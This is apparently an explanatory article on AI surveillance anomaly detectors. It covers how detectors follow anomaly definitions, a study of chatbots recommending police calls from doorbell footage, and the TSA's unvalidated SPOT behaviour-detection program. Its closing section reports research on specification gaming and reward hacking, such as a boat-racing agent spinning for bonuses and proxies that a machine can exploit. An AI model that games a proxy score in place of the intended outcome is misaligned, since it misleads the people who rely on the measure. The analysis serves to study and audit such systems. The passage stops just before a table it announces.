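The general models follow definitions to some extent in the joined clips. In the natural videos, which are more like footage from a station, the matching definition helped them no more than the definition of the other event did. This may be because the two halves of a joined clip come from different videos with different settings, while a fight and a shooting in a natural video may involve the same people in the same street.

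The scoring may explain part of the failure. The general models had to output a number between 0.00 and 1.00, which produces many ties, and ties push the measured gain toward zero. But ties are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same scoring still showed clear gains in the joined clips. The sample is also small, and these are open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The largest commercial models may do better, which a buyer can check by swapping the definition on the same footage.

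A frame's score also does not identify the person who caused it. If the vendor and the pickpocket are both in view, the guard needs to know which of them triggered the alert. *TAU-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that describe an anomaly well can also follow the right person or object through the video. In one case, a model plausibly described a car hitting a fuel pump, then tracked a different vehicle. Even when given the correct description, the best of six models scored only 55.8 out of 100 for outlining the right target. In the station, a model could describe a theft convincingly and still draw a box around the wrong passenger.

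### Scoring one definition against others

DeCoS tries to cure definition blindness by making definitions compete. It starts with a general detector's estimate $g_t$ that something is wrong in frame $t$. It then uses CLIP to measure how much better each definition fits the frame than a description of normal video does, and subtracts the average over all the definitions. This gives a margin $M_{t,c}$ for definition $c$. A small trained network adds a correction $r_{t,c}$, also with its average removed, and the score is

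$$S_{t,c} = g_t\,(M_{t,c} + \rho\, r_{t,c})$$

where $\rho$ is fixed at 0.45. Suppose "theft", "fighting" and "falling" fit a frame by 0.30, 0.24 and 0.06. Their average is 0.20, so the margins are 0.10, 0.04 and −0.14. If $g_t$ is 0.9 and the correction is zero, the scores are 0.09, 0.036 and −0.126. They add up to zero, so the software can't raise the score for every definition just because the frame looks alarming.

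DeCoS had the best result in every column of the table. But on the old Drift@5 test, it scored 78.5 percent on UCF-Crime, below LaGoVAD's 79.7, though DeCoS's results varied by several points between training runs. A buyer who relied on that test could have chosen LaGoVAD, which ignores the buyer's instructions.

DeCoS needs alternative definitions to compare. If the operator supplies only one, DeCoS compares it with "a video of normal", and its score for ranking the requested event above other anomalies on UCF-Crime falls from 76.1 to 69.3. "Suspicious behavior" has no obvious alternatives, so the operator would have to list some, such as "waiting", "selling goods" and "sleeping". Choosing them would require her to define much of what counts as suspicious herself.

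Song and Lee also replaced the names of events with descriptions, and DeCoS still scored 72.0 on UCF-Crime. Some of those descriptions still require the model to judge intent, which is what makes suspicion difficult. Arson becomes "a person deliberately setting property on fire", and one version of shoplifting has a customer "secretly hiding" goods. A camera records the fire and the hand in the coat, but the model has to infer that the person is acting deliberately or secretly.

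Song and Lee acknowledge that all their definitions come from existing datasets, that some events with unfamiliar names resemble ones in the training data, and that 43 natural videos is a small sample. Their results do not establish that DeCoS can follow every definition a user might write. Even if it could, the meaning of "suspicious behavior" would remain unsettled.

### Definitions that users would really change

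Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *ESOM* that Drift@5 uses unnatural definitions, some of which count explosions or traffic accidents as normal. Few real users would want that. Song and Lee's tests are open to a similar objection, since they also require detectors to rank one serious event above another. People are more likely to disagree about smoking, jaywalking or a pet in a meeting room.

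Liu and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 770 surveillance videos with definitions that suit each scene. The same pet can be an anomaly under one definition and normal under another. The detector must find when the event happens and choose the right category from a list, or report that nothing on the list occurred. Some categories are similar, such as riding a bicycle with one hand and cycling with a passenger.

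The paper's own detector, ESOM, reached an AUROC of 59.2 percent, compared with 86.2 percent on UCF-Crime, and chose the right category 32.7 percent of the time. The two datasets differ in their videos as well as their definitions, so the wording does not explain the whole drop. But detectors do worst on the minor rules that a station manager would want to edit. LaGoVAD scored 48.2 percent for timing and chose the right category 9.3 percent of the time.

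Before ESOM passes the user's text to the video model, a language model rewrites it as a table. For each category, the table lists what counts, what looks similar but does not count, and when the event starts and ends. The table uses letters instead of category names so that the associations of a word such as "abuse" have less influence. On UCF-Crime, this substitution raised ESOM's classification score from 37.5 to 41.3 out of 100.

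If the station operator typed "loitering", the table might include standing by the ticket machines for a long time but exclude waiting on a bench. Nobody at the station would have made that decision. A vendor who shows her the table gives her a useful draft to correct, and she may notice cases she had not considered. If the vendor doesn't show it to her, she can't see how the language model completed her objective.

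### Prompts that settle ambiguous cases

Researchers make the same decisions when they write prompts by hand. *QVAD* (Bekit, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses a small vision-language model to describe a clip and a language model to judge the description. The researchers write a different prompt for each dataset because the datasets define anomalies differently.

The prompt for ComplexVAD, a dataset filmed in a single place, includes an instruction to ignore intent and lists "ambiguous activity" as normal. The prompt for UBNormal, a dataset with many scenes, lists lingering near an entrance and repeated pacing as elevated risks. The prompt for UCF-Crime lists eleven kinds of event and includes an instruction to be conservative because normal activity is far more common. The table shows the result of applying each prompt literally to the five people in the station, assuming the camera captures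 the theft.

| | UCF-Crime prompt | ComplexVAD prompt | UBNormal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting traveler | – | – | flag, if the machines are near an entrance |
| Rough sleeper | – | – | flag |
| Street vendor | – | – | flag, if watching for staff is "monitoring" |
| Lost tourist | – | flag, for an unusual path | flag |
| Pickpocket | flag | flag | flag |

The software and the video would be the same in all three columns. The first prompt would suit the theft officer, but with the third, the model would flag nearly everyone she considers harmless. All three prompts contain words that the model has to interpret, such as "unusual" and "monitoring".

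A single sentence can settle every contested case at once. Suppose the operator adds "If the activity is ambiguous, answer normal" to her instruction, and the model classifies all five people's activity as ambiguous. It then flags nobody. If she writes "report it" instead of "answer normal", it flags all five. Either sentence reduces the 32 detectors that comply with "Report suspicious people" to one, without anyone considering whether the rough sleeper and the pickpocket should get the same answer. The sentence still leaves the model to determine which cases are ambiguous.

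Numerical scales can contain similar decisions. To build their benchmark, Yang and colleagues had a model rate short stretches of video from 0 to 1, and called scores from 0.46 to 0.64 "suspicious or ambiguous". Their software smoothed the scores, then started an event at 0.65 and ended it when the score fell below 0.40. Ambiguous behavior therefore could not start an event but could prolong one. If a man shoved someone and then stood around looking uneasy, the event could include the time he spent standing there.

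People checked the results and discarded videos whose ambiguity they could not resolve. Because every video in the finished benchmark contains an anomaly, and the detection score counts only the anomalies a model finds, a model that answered "abnormal" every time would score 100 percent. Six models scored between 89 and 98 percent, but these scores don't measure how a model would treat the waiting traveler.

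QVAD also uses follow-up questions to handle ambiguity. In one clip, a person stood beside an open car door with a long, thin object, and the language model first classified the scene as normal. Its first follow-up question was whether the person was trying to open or manipulate the door, and the vision-language model's answer was no. The next question was whether the object was going into the car. The answer was yes, and the system reported possible theft or vandalism. On UCF-Crime, two such questions raised the AUROC from 77.2 to 84.3 percent.

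However, QVAD asks further questions only while the estimated probability of an anomaly is below 0.7. It can therefore reassess a clip that first looks normal up to two more times and flag it, but it doesn't check whether a high first score was a mistake. For the waiting traveler, the most useful question might be "Is she looking at the arrivals board?", but the system would not ask it if her first score were 0.75. An operator who uses this method should have it ask further questions after high scores too.

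### Asking about a crime and asking about the police

Wording can matter even when the instruction is one short question. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) tested this in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, using 928 videos that owners of Ring doorbell cameras had shared publicly in 2019. Each video showed one person near a home. Annotators found a theft or break-in in about 39 percent of them. In the rest, people waited at the door, left or talked to a resident.

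The researchers showed GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten frames from each video and asked two separate questions, "Is there a crime happening?" and "Should the police be called?" They asked each question three times, which gave 2,784 responses per model and question. GPT-4 refused to answer the police question about 81 percent of the time, and its figures below exclude refusals. For Gemini and Claude, the last column is calculated from the paper's counts of answers. For GPT-4, it gives the rates in majority-white and majority-minority neighborhoods.

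| Model | "Yes" to a crime, all videos | "Yes" to the police, no crime annotated | "Yes" to the police, crime annotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 11.9% | 35.3% and 42.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 38.5% | about 58% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | about 12% | 43.0% | about 47% |

The models rarely answered that a crime was happening but often recommended calling the police. In one video, a person stood at a door looking at some papers. GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening. When asked whether to call the police, it described the same person as "suspiciously lingering" and suggested possible mail theft.

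Jain and colleagues call this norm inconsistency, meaning that a model applies different norms in similar situations. The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, because a resident can reasonably call the police before a crime happens or after the thief has left. Both prompts also described the subject as "an unfamiliar person near someone's home", which may have made caution seem appropriate. Even so, the recommendations depended too little on what people did. Crimes appeared in 39 percent of all the videos, in 41 percent of those where Claude recommended calling the police, and in 49 percent of those where Gemini did.

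The models also disagreed with one another. With "it depends" counted as a separate kind of answer, GPT-4 and Gemini gave different kinds of answer for 30 percent of videos, Gemini and Claude for 65 percent, and GPT-4 and Claude for 77 percent. Chance explains little of this disagreement, since each model gave contradictory answers on fewer than 10 percent of videos when the question was repeated. A homeowner's choice of vendor would therefore determine which definition of suspicion was applied, though the homeowner would not see that definition.

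To find out which details affected the models' answers, the researchers fitted a linear regression that predicted each answer from the activity, time of day, neighborhood, and the person's skin tone and gender. Night raised the chance of a "yes" by 33 to 48 percentage points. For Gemini, immediately leaving the door raised it by 32 points compared with waiting there, while theft raised it by only 24. Claude was less likely to recommend the police for a car break-in than for someone waiting at a door.

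Together, these factors explained 37 percent of the variance in GPT-4's answers, 25 percent in Gemini's and 10 percent in Claude's. Jain and colleagues consider it arbitrary that so much of the variation depends on other things. The regression doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it included no data on clothing, facial expressions or objects, and a linear model can fit yes-or-no answers poorly even when they follow a sensible rule.

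With other factors held equal, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighborhoods where more of the residents were white. Skin tone, which the researchers had expected to matter, made no significant difference for GPT-4 or Claude. Gemini recommended calling the police slightly less often for people with dark skin, partly because it gave more ambiguous answers about them.

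The prompts did not mention the neighborhood, so the models must have responded to something in the images that differed between these places. The gap in recommendations did not always go in the same direction. Among videos with an annotated crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in majority-white neighborhoods (65 versus 52 percent). When there was no crime, all three models had similar rates in both kinds of neighborhood. An audit that compared only light-skinned and dark-skinned people would have missed this pattern.

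Developers have since replaced all three models, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. The sensitivity to wording may have lasted longer. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports that language models can give contradictory ethical judgments after slight changes to a question's wording, but the supporting studies it cites are from 2023 and 2024.

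An operator can run the experiment on her own model in an afternoon. She needs a few hundred clips from her station, both questions, and a version of each prompt that says "a person" instead of "an unfamiliar person". She should also ask her staff the same questions, a comparison that Jain and colleagues left for later work. If the staff also say to call the police for 40 percent of harmless visitors, rewriting the prompt will not help her much.

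## Testing whether the signs predict harm and setting the alarm threshold

A model that follows its definition exactly is still useless if the signs in that definition are unrelated to harm. The best-documented attempt to test such signs involved human observers. In 2003, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security at American airports, began training officers to identify dangerous passengers by their behavior, in a program called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined SPOT several times between 2010 and 2019.

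### How SPOT worked

Officers worked in pairs beside the line for the security checkpoint. They had memorized a list of signs of stress, fear and deception, each worth a number of points. TSA kept most of the list secret, but a later version included the way a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. The officers had about 30 seconds to look at each passenger, sometimes while making small talk, and added up the points in their heads:

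$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the officer sees sign $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the number of points for that sign. If the score passed a threshold, the officers referred the passenger for further screening, which took 13 minutes on average. They searched the passenger and their bags, checked their travel documents and looked for more signs during a casual conversation. If the score passed a second threshold, or the passenger had something like a forged passport, the officers called the police, who could question, arrest or release the passenger.

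Both officers had to agree that a passenger had passed the first threshold, but they did not have to see the same signs. One might count a nervous swallow and the other wide-open eyes, so their agreement would be poor evidence that either sign was present.

### Deployment before validation

TSA put SPOT into airports across the country before anyone had established that the signs identified dangerous passengers, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010). Early trials in New England had tested only whether airports could run the program. By March 2010, about 3,000 officers were working at 161 airports, at a cost of $212 million a year.

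TSA officials replied that they had needed to address threats that other layers of security might miss, and that nobody had ever rigorously validated a large program of this kind. They had used professional judgment to set the points. Paul Ekman, whose emotion research TSA had drawn on, told GAO it was unclear whether the signs and points could work in an airport, because no credible research had tested them there.

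The table gives the results for two periods. The later figures come from GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) and cover 49 airports.

| | May 2004 to August 2008 | Fiscal years 2011 and 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers boarding at SPOT airports | About 2 billion | – |
| Referred for further screening | 151,943 | About 61,000 |
| Referred to police | 14,104 | About 8,700 |
| Arrested | 1,083 | 365 |
| Arrests as a share of referrals | 0.7% | 0.6% |

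In the first period, police arrested 427 people over their immigration status, 209 on outstanding warrants, 166 for forged documents and 125 for suspected drugs. TSA counted these arrests among its results but could not identify a direct link to terrorism in any of them. In the second period, air marshals forwarded 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to look for such links, and TSA rarely, if ever, learned the outcome.

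GAO also traced people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots. At least 16 of them had passed through SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions. One was on his way to Pakistan to train for an attack on the New York subway.

These trips are weaker evidence against SPOT than they appear. Officers referred only about one boarding passenger in 13,000. Even if the signs had made a plotter a hundred times as likely to be referred as anyone else, officers would have had an 84 percent chance of referring none of the 23. Someone flying to a training camp may also have nothing to hide at the checkpoint and no reason to look afraid. For the same reasons, the lack of terrorists among the 1,083 people arrested does not prove the signs were worthless.

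The same caution applies to Quiet Skies, a separate TSA program in which air marshals watched flagged passengers. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended it in June 2025 and said it had never stopped a terrorist. Because so few passengers are terrorists, a program that worked moderately well might also have stopped none. Noem also said officials had abused the program, a complaint that did not depend on how many terrorists it found.

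### What research on lying can establish

By 2012, SPOT had cost about $900 million and was running at 176 airports. For its 2013 audit, GAO reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. People judging whether someone was lying were right 54 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. An officer who was 54 percent accurate with both liars and honest people would wrongly accuse 46 percent of the honest people.

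*Aviation Security*, Lord's (2013) GAO testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that three of the reviews gave this average and the fourth found no effects that differed significantly from chance. One review found that people trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better than others. Another found that liars in experiments moved their hands, feet and legs less, contrary to the common belief that they move them more.

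The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent agency, objected that most of these experiments involved trivial lies told in laboratories, where volunteers have far less to fear than a person on a suicide mission. It also complained that GAO had ignored research on what people say, although talking to passengers was a large part of the officers' work. GAO answered that the research included high-stakes cases, such as a police interview with an accused murderer, and that officers interviewed passengers only after selecting them. This last point is not entirely convincing, because GAO's own description of SPOT includes brief conversations with people still in line.

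The department's main defense was that SPOT looked for simple emotions such as fear and stress, and sent people who showed them for a closer search, rather than trying to identify liars or terrorists. In 2008, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had found that behavior is a better guide to simple emotions than to deception. It found no scientific support for inferring more complex mental states from behavior.

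This defense changes the objective. TSA's strategic plan stated that behavior detection "must be dedicated to finding individuals with the intent to do harm". If the goal is to find frightened people, the signs may be valid, but many passengers are afraid of flying or of missing a connection. TSA would still need evidence that frightened passengers are more dangerous than calm ones.

The department also cited a 2013 review by the research organization RAND, which saw "current value and unrealized potential" in behavioral indicators as part of a system to detect attacks. But RAND's definition of behavioral indicators was much broader and included phone tracking, online activity and patterns of communication. RAND also discussed fleeting facial expressions, which researchers at the time could identify only by spending hours on a few seconds of video. None of this was part of SPOT, and RAND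 said it could not judge SPOT because too little information about the program was public.

RAND considered automated analysis promising but immature. Software can now process video far faster than those researchers could, which removes one of RAND's practical objections, but faster processing does not provide the missing evidence that a particular expression means someone is planning an attack.

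### The 2011 validation study

The department had meanwhile paid a contractor to test SPOT on real passengers. The contractor could not count terrorists, so it classified passengers as "high-risk" if they had forged documents, carried seriously prohibited or illegal items, or were arrested.

One part of the study tested 41 signs using records of 247,630 referrals. The contractor reported that 14 of them were significantly more common among high-risk passengers. When GAO repeated the analysis with all the records, 18 signs were positively related to at least one of these outcomes, and 20 were negatively related to at least one. The department replied that GAO's statistical methods had introduced errors. GAO also considered the records unreliable, partly because the database had room for only eight behaviors and six signs of deception per passenger.

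Another difficulty is that the records include only people whom officers had already referred. Suppose officers refer anyone who shows either of two signs, a useless one and one that is common among smugglers. Among the people they refer, everyone without the useless sign must have the other one. The useless sign will therefore seem to indicate a safer passenger, even though it is unrelated to smuggling among passengers in general. So the 20 negative results do not prove that those signs led officers to safer people. The station operator would have the same problem if she reviewed only the clips that her software flagged.

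The other part of the study avoided this problem by comparing 23,265 passengers whom officers had chosen using SPOT with 71,589 chosen at random. Depending on the outcome, SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely to find a high-risk passenger. This would be impressive if officers had treated both groups alike, but GAO found several reasons to doubt that they had:

- Officers knew which passengers were in which group, and may have searched the random ones less carefully.
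- Passengers chosen using SPOT started the search with enough points to have passed the first threshold, while most of the others started with few or none. Both groups needed the same total for a referral to the police. If, for illustration, a search took 4 points and a police referral took 6, one group needed 2 more points and the other needed up to 6. Without a police referral, there could be no arrest.
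- The team collected 61 percent of the random sample between July and September 2010, but only 33 percent of the SPOT sample. Summer travelers may differ from those at other times of year.
- Some officers did not choose at random. At one airport, they called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger.

The reasons for arrest also differed. Everyone arrested from the random group had forged documents or illegal or seriously prohibited items. Most of those arrested from the SPOT group had neither, and were arrested for reasons such as warrants, drunkenness or disorderly conduct. The contractor had trained officers to screen both groups identically, and the department maintained that the flaws were too small to change the conclusion. SPOT may well have been better than chance at finding some of these people, but the study can't show how much better.

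Members of the department's own advisory committee suggested better designs. One proposed having some officers select the passengers and others search them. The committee met for one day and saw neither the data nor the full report.

### Differences between officers and airports

If the signs had a clear meaning, officers who watched similar crowds should have referred similar numbers of people. GAO compared the referral rates of 2,199 officers over two years. The average was 1.57 referrals per 160 hours of work, but individual rates ranged from 0 to 26. At least 76 officers took part in no referrals.

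The airport explained more of this variation than anything else, while the officers' age, experience, education and other characteristics together explained only 3 percent. TSA pointed out that airports differ in their passengers, airlines and how readily the police respond. These differences could reasonably explain some of the variation, but TSA could not supply the data to test this. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret certain behaviors differently.

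Some officers may have responded to appearance instead of behavior. Five of the 25 officers said that profiling was happening at their airports, and another seven contacted the auditors to report it. TSA's investigators had already concluded that a manager at Newark had directed some profiling, but they found no evidence of it in Honolulu. In Boston, the department's inspector general found evidence of "appearance profiling" but no sign of racial profiling to meet quotas. SPOT's database had no field for race, so GAO could not check the referrals for racial profiling. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that TSA's checklists for supervisors still did not include a check for profiling, which the department agreed to fix.

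Selection by appearance can also make behavioral signs seem more predictive than they are. In a small 2010 study of a similar program abroad, security officials were more likely to question people selected for their behavior than people selected at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the people selected for their behavior with people of similar appearance.

### The evidence for 36 signs

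In 2015, Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency submitted evidence for its signs. TSA shortened its list from 94 signs to 36 and hired a contractor to look for research that supported them. The agency eventually gave the auditors 178 sources.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reports that 137 of the 178 sources TSA cited were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations, screenshots of medical websites and similar material. Another 21 discussed research without presenting any of their own. The remaining 20 were original research, but five did not meet accepted standards and 12 did not support the signs for which TSA had cited them. The other three supported eight of the 36 signs, and seven of those eight had only one supporting source each.

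The other 28 signs may still have some value, since GAO assessed TSA's evidence and did not test the signs on passengers. But TSA had used behavior detection for more than a decade, and its officers had searched people because of it. BuzzFeed put the program at about 2,400 officers and $186 million when the audit came out.

TSA ended the stand-alone program in 2017 and moved about 2,660 screeners to ordinary checkpoint work, according to GAO's web page tracking the recommendations of its audit *Aviation Security* (2013). TSA officials said the audit was one of several reasons for employing fewer behavior detection officers. But in 2019, GAO found that trained screeners were still using behavior detection, mostly alongside dog teams.

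### Why rare targets produce false alarms

Even a detector far better than anything TSA could demonstrate would produce mostly false alerts when the people it is meant to find are very rare. Suppose 100,000 people pass through the station every day and one of them is the pickpocket. The software flags 90 percent of thieves and 1 percent of everyone else. On an average day, it produces 0.9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a thousand is correct.

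If $\pi$ is the base rate, $d$ the share of thieves the software detects and $f$ the false positive rate, then the hit rate is

$$h = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Solving for $f$ gives the false positive rate that a chosen hit rate requires:

$$f = \frac{d\pi(1-h)}{h(1-\pi)}$$

When one alert in ten is correct, $h$ is 0.1 and $f$ is about 0.0081 percent, or one harmless person in 12,300. The table shows other values.

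| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.0081% | 8.1 | 10% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 47% |

Detecting every thief instead of 90 percent of them would barely help, because the detector would still produce 1,000 false alerts for each correct one. The operator gains much more by reducing false alarms or by using the software where thefts are more common. If 100 thieves came to the station every day, about 8 percent of the original detector's alerts would be correct.

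A second check can also help. If a guard watches each clip and dismisses 99 percent of the false alerts but only 10 percent of the correct ones, about ten false alerts and 0.8 correct ones remain each day. This works only if the guard has information that the software lacks. In SPOT's second stage, officers relied partly on further signs of stress, which an innocent person may show because of being searched.

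### The threshold as a value judgment

The operator can use statistics to estimate how many false alerts and missed thieves there will be at each threshold. She also needs to decide how bad each kind of error is.

Let $p$ be the probability that a particular person is a thief, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. If she flags the person, her expected cost from a mistake is $(1-p)C_F$. If she doesn't, it is $pC_M$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when $pC_M > (1-p)C_F$, which is the same as

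$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

Suppose a successful theft costs the victim \$1,000. If a staff member responds by glancing at the person, a false alarm might cost 50 cents of working time, so the threshold is $0.50/1{,}000.50$, or about 0.05 percent. If armed officers stop the person instead, a false alarm can terrify and humiliate them and put them at some risk of being shot. If the operator values that harm at \$9,000, the threshold rises to $9{,}000/10{,}000$, or 90 percent.

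With a hit rate of 0.09 percent, the detector's alerts justify a glance on average, because the glances cost about \$500 a day and prevent \$900 in losses. This assumes that a glance always stops the theft. If glances work only half the time, they prevent \$450 in losses a day and are no longer worth the cost. Armed stops would impose \$9 million of harm on innocent people every day to prevent the same \$900 loss. The software, camera and passengers are identical whether the response is a glance or an armed stop, so nobody can choose a sensible threshold without knowing who will respond to the alerts.

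These dollar figures are invented, and people could dispute any real ones. The operator pays for staff time, but a wrongful stop mostly harms the traveler who has to wait. An operator who counts only her own expenses will set the threshold too low.

The rule also requires a real probability, and a detector's score usually isn't one. Suppose a score of 0.9 correctly indicates a 90 percent chance of crime, or odds of 9 to 1, in a dataset where half the videos contain a crime, as in UCF-Crime. At the station, where there is one thief among 100,000 people, the same evidence gives odds of only 9 to 99,999. That is a probability of about 0.009 percent, which is too low to justify even a glance.

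A missed terrorist attack can cost so much that the rule justifies a search even when an attack is very unlikely. If a search costs \$50 and an attack costs \$10 billion, the rule justifies a search whenever the chance of an attack is above one in 200 million. If one passenger in 100 million were planning an attack that a search would stop, TSA should search everyone, whatever their behavior. The rule would then justify searches based on signs that don't predict attacks as well as searches based on signs that do.

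A better test is whether TSA finds more attackers by looking for the signs than it would by spending the same money on something else. TSA spent about \$398 million on SPOT in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, or very roughly \$5,000 per referral. When TSA analyzed the return on this investment, it considered only a catastrophic attack, and GAO criticized it for not explaining why. TSA also relied on the flawed 2011 study for evidence that officers were effective.

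### Testing a detector that has no confirmed cases

Measuring the share of attackers that a detector finds requires known attackers who passed in front of it, and TSA had very few possible cases. Some of the travelers in the 2010 audit had allegedly been flying abroad to train or to carry out attacks, and GAO suggested studying airport video of such people for common signs. But a handful of cases is too few to measure a detection rate, and someone whose target is abroad may behave differently at a checkpoint from someone about to attack a plane. TSA therefore could not calculate the detection rate for SPOT's stated target, and data on more passengers with no attackers among them would not have helped.

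With funding from the Department of Homeland Security, the American Institutes for Research collected descriptions of how suicide attackers elsewhere had looked and behaved during their attacks. Such descriptions may suggest signs worth testing, but they leave out how often harmless people in the same places look and behave the same way. Witnesses who know that a bomb went off may also remember the attacker as more nervous than he seemed at the time.

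Behavior detection is harder to test than other parts of airport security. An inspector can test a dog by hiding an imitation bomb in a suitcase, but cannot test behavior detection the same way, because a person posing as an attacker has no real intention to kill. In 2017, GAO noted that TSA had data on the effectiveness of its checkpoints, baggage screening and explosives-detection dogs, but not of behavior detection.

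TSA's 2012 plan listed several things the agency could measure. Officers could score the same footage separately to see whether they agreed on the signs. Actors could try to get prohibited items through a checkpoint under stressful conditions. TSA could also compare how often searches found something when passengers were chosen by behavior and when they were chosen at random. By June 2013, TSA had collected some information for 18 of the plan's 40 measures. The plan also called for justifying the use of things like forged documents as a stand-in for terrorism, but TSA did not expect to measure that connection precisely.

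None of these tests fully establishes that the signs predict harm. Officers can agree with one another and all be wrong. An actor who faces no real danger during a test is probably less afraid than an attacker, though a well-trained attacker might be calmer. Finding more forged passports than a random search would show that the signs help find forged passports, but not that they help find attackers.

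The station operator has an easier task if she limits her objective to theft, because thefts happen regularly and victims report many of them. For each report, she can find the theft on the recordings and check whether the software flagged the thief. At one theft a day, she would need more than three months to collect 100 cases. If the software had flagged 90 of those thieves, its true detection rate would probably be between 83 and 94 percent, at least for the kinds of theft that people report and cameras capture.

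She can measure false alarms much faster. To be 95 percent confident that the false positive rate is below 0.0081 percent, she would need to observe about 37,000 harmless people without a false alert. That many people pass through her station in less than half a day, although she should spread the test over different hours and seasons. If a detector fails this test, she can reject it within a week, without waiting for a theft.

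## Checking for specification gaming

A detector can also pass tests like these by specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as satisfying "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One example is a student who copies homework to get a good mark. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective, and a program in a boat-racing game that spun in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the course.

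Video detectors may be doing something similar. Researchers usually rank them on UCF-Crime by AUROC, which compares frames showing a crime with ordinary frames from every video in the test. A station guard needs to compare frames from the same camera. Suppose frames showing a theft on camera A score 0.7, ordinary frames from camera A score 0.8, and ordinary frames from camera B score 0.1. If nine in ten ordinary frames come from B, the AUROC is 90 percent, even though the detector ranks the theft below every ordinary frame from camera A.

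Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, kept the detectors' scores and changed only which frames they compared. DSANet, a detector published this year, had an AUROC of 89.4 percent when frames were compared across all videos, but 69.8 percent when they were compared only within the same video. A version of another detector, Pi-VAD, had a slightly lower overall AUROC of 88.0 percent but reached 77.8 percent within videos. A buyer who relied on the usual overall ranking would have chosen DSANet, which is worse at finding when something happened, much as Drift@5 favored a definition-blind detector. The lower within-video scores alone don't prove gaming, because frames from one video look alike and are harder for any detector to rank.

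### Leaving something out of the score

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why it can be dangerous to maximize a score that omits something people value. In the paper's model, a person cares about $L$ things, and $s_1, \dots, s_L$ are the amounts of each. More of any of them is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point nobody can increase one without reducing another. The person gives a machine a score that depends on only $J$ of these things, where $J < L$.

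When the machine reaches a state that maximizes the score, everything the score omits must be at its minimum. Suppose one omitted thing, $s_k$, were still above its minimum. The machine could reduce $s_k$ slightly without lowering the score, then use the freed resources to increase something the score includes. That would raise the score, so the score could not have been at its maximum.

The person could still be better off overall if the minimum is tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the person's overall welfare eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one thing omitted from the objective must be able to fall very low. Diminishing returns usually satisfy the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that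 recommends content, whose objective includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

A station meets some of these conditions. Staff have limited time, and lowering a given detector's threshold to catch more thieves also flags more harmless people. Returns also diminish, because the detector catches the most obvious thieves first. But the damage has a limit, because guards can't disturb more people than pass through the station. The theorem also assumes that the machine keeps improving its score for as long as it can, whereas a vendor may set a threshold once and leave it alone.

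The biggest difference is that the model contains only one person with one set of values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work. The station operator could be satisfied with a result that would count as a disaster if her score included the travelers' interests.

### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse and colleagues ask when someone can improve a proxy without any risk of making the real objective worse. Let $J_1$ be the true value of a way of acting and $J_2$ its value according to the proxy. They call the pair hackable if there are two ways of acting, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

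$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have the other two cleaned. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but whenever the proxy ranks one set of clean rooms above another, the owner likes the first at least as much as the second.

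This safety disappears if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only on half of all days, earns an average of 0.5 from the second proxy. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns nothing, but is worth twice as much to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a machine can vary its behavior freely, including by choosing at random, the only safe proxies are those that rank every way of acting exactly as the true objective does, and a useless one that gives everything the same score.

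If the list of possible behaviors is finite and the behaviors are not all equivalent, at least one safe proxy always exists that is neither useless nor a copy of the true ranking. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone will find this proxy or that it will be easy to measure.

Both theorems apply to simplified environments with a finite number of situations and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A neural network with millions of adjustable weights is more like the robot that can do anything, while a product with three preset thresholds is more like the one with a short list. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts conflicts that training would probably never discover. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a flawed proxy led to gaming in five of nine settings.

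### One detector with three settings

Suppose ten thieves and 100,000 harmless people now pass through the station every day, and a guard checks the bag of everyone the software flags. The operator pays the vendor for each thief caught, and the contract has no terms about anyone else. In the last column, a prevented theft is worth \$1,000 and a needless bag check costs \$10.

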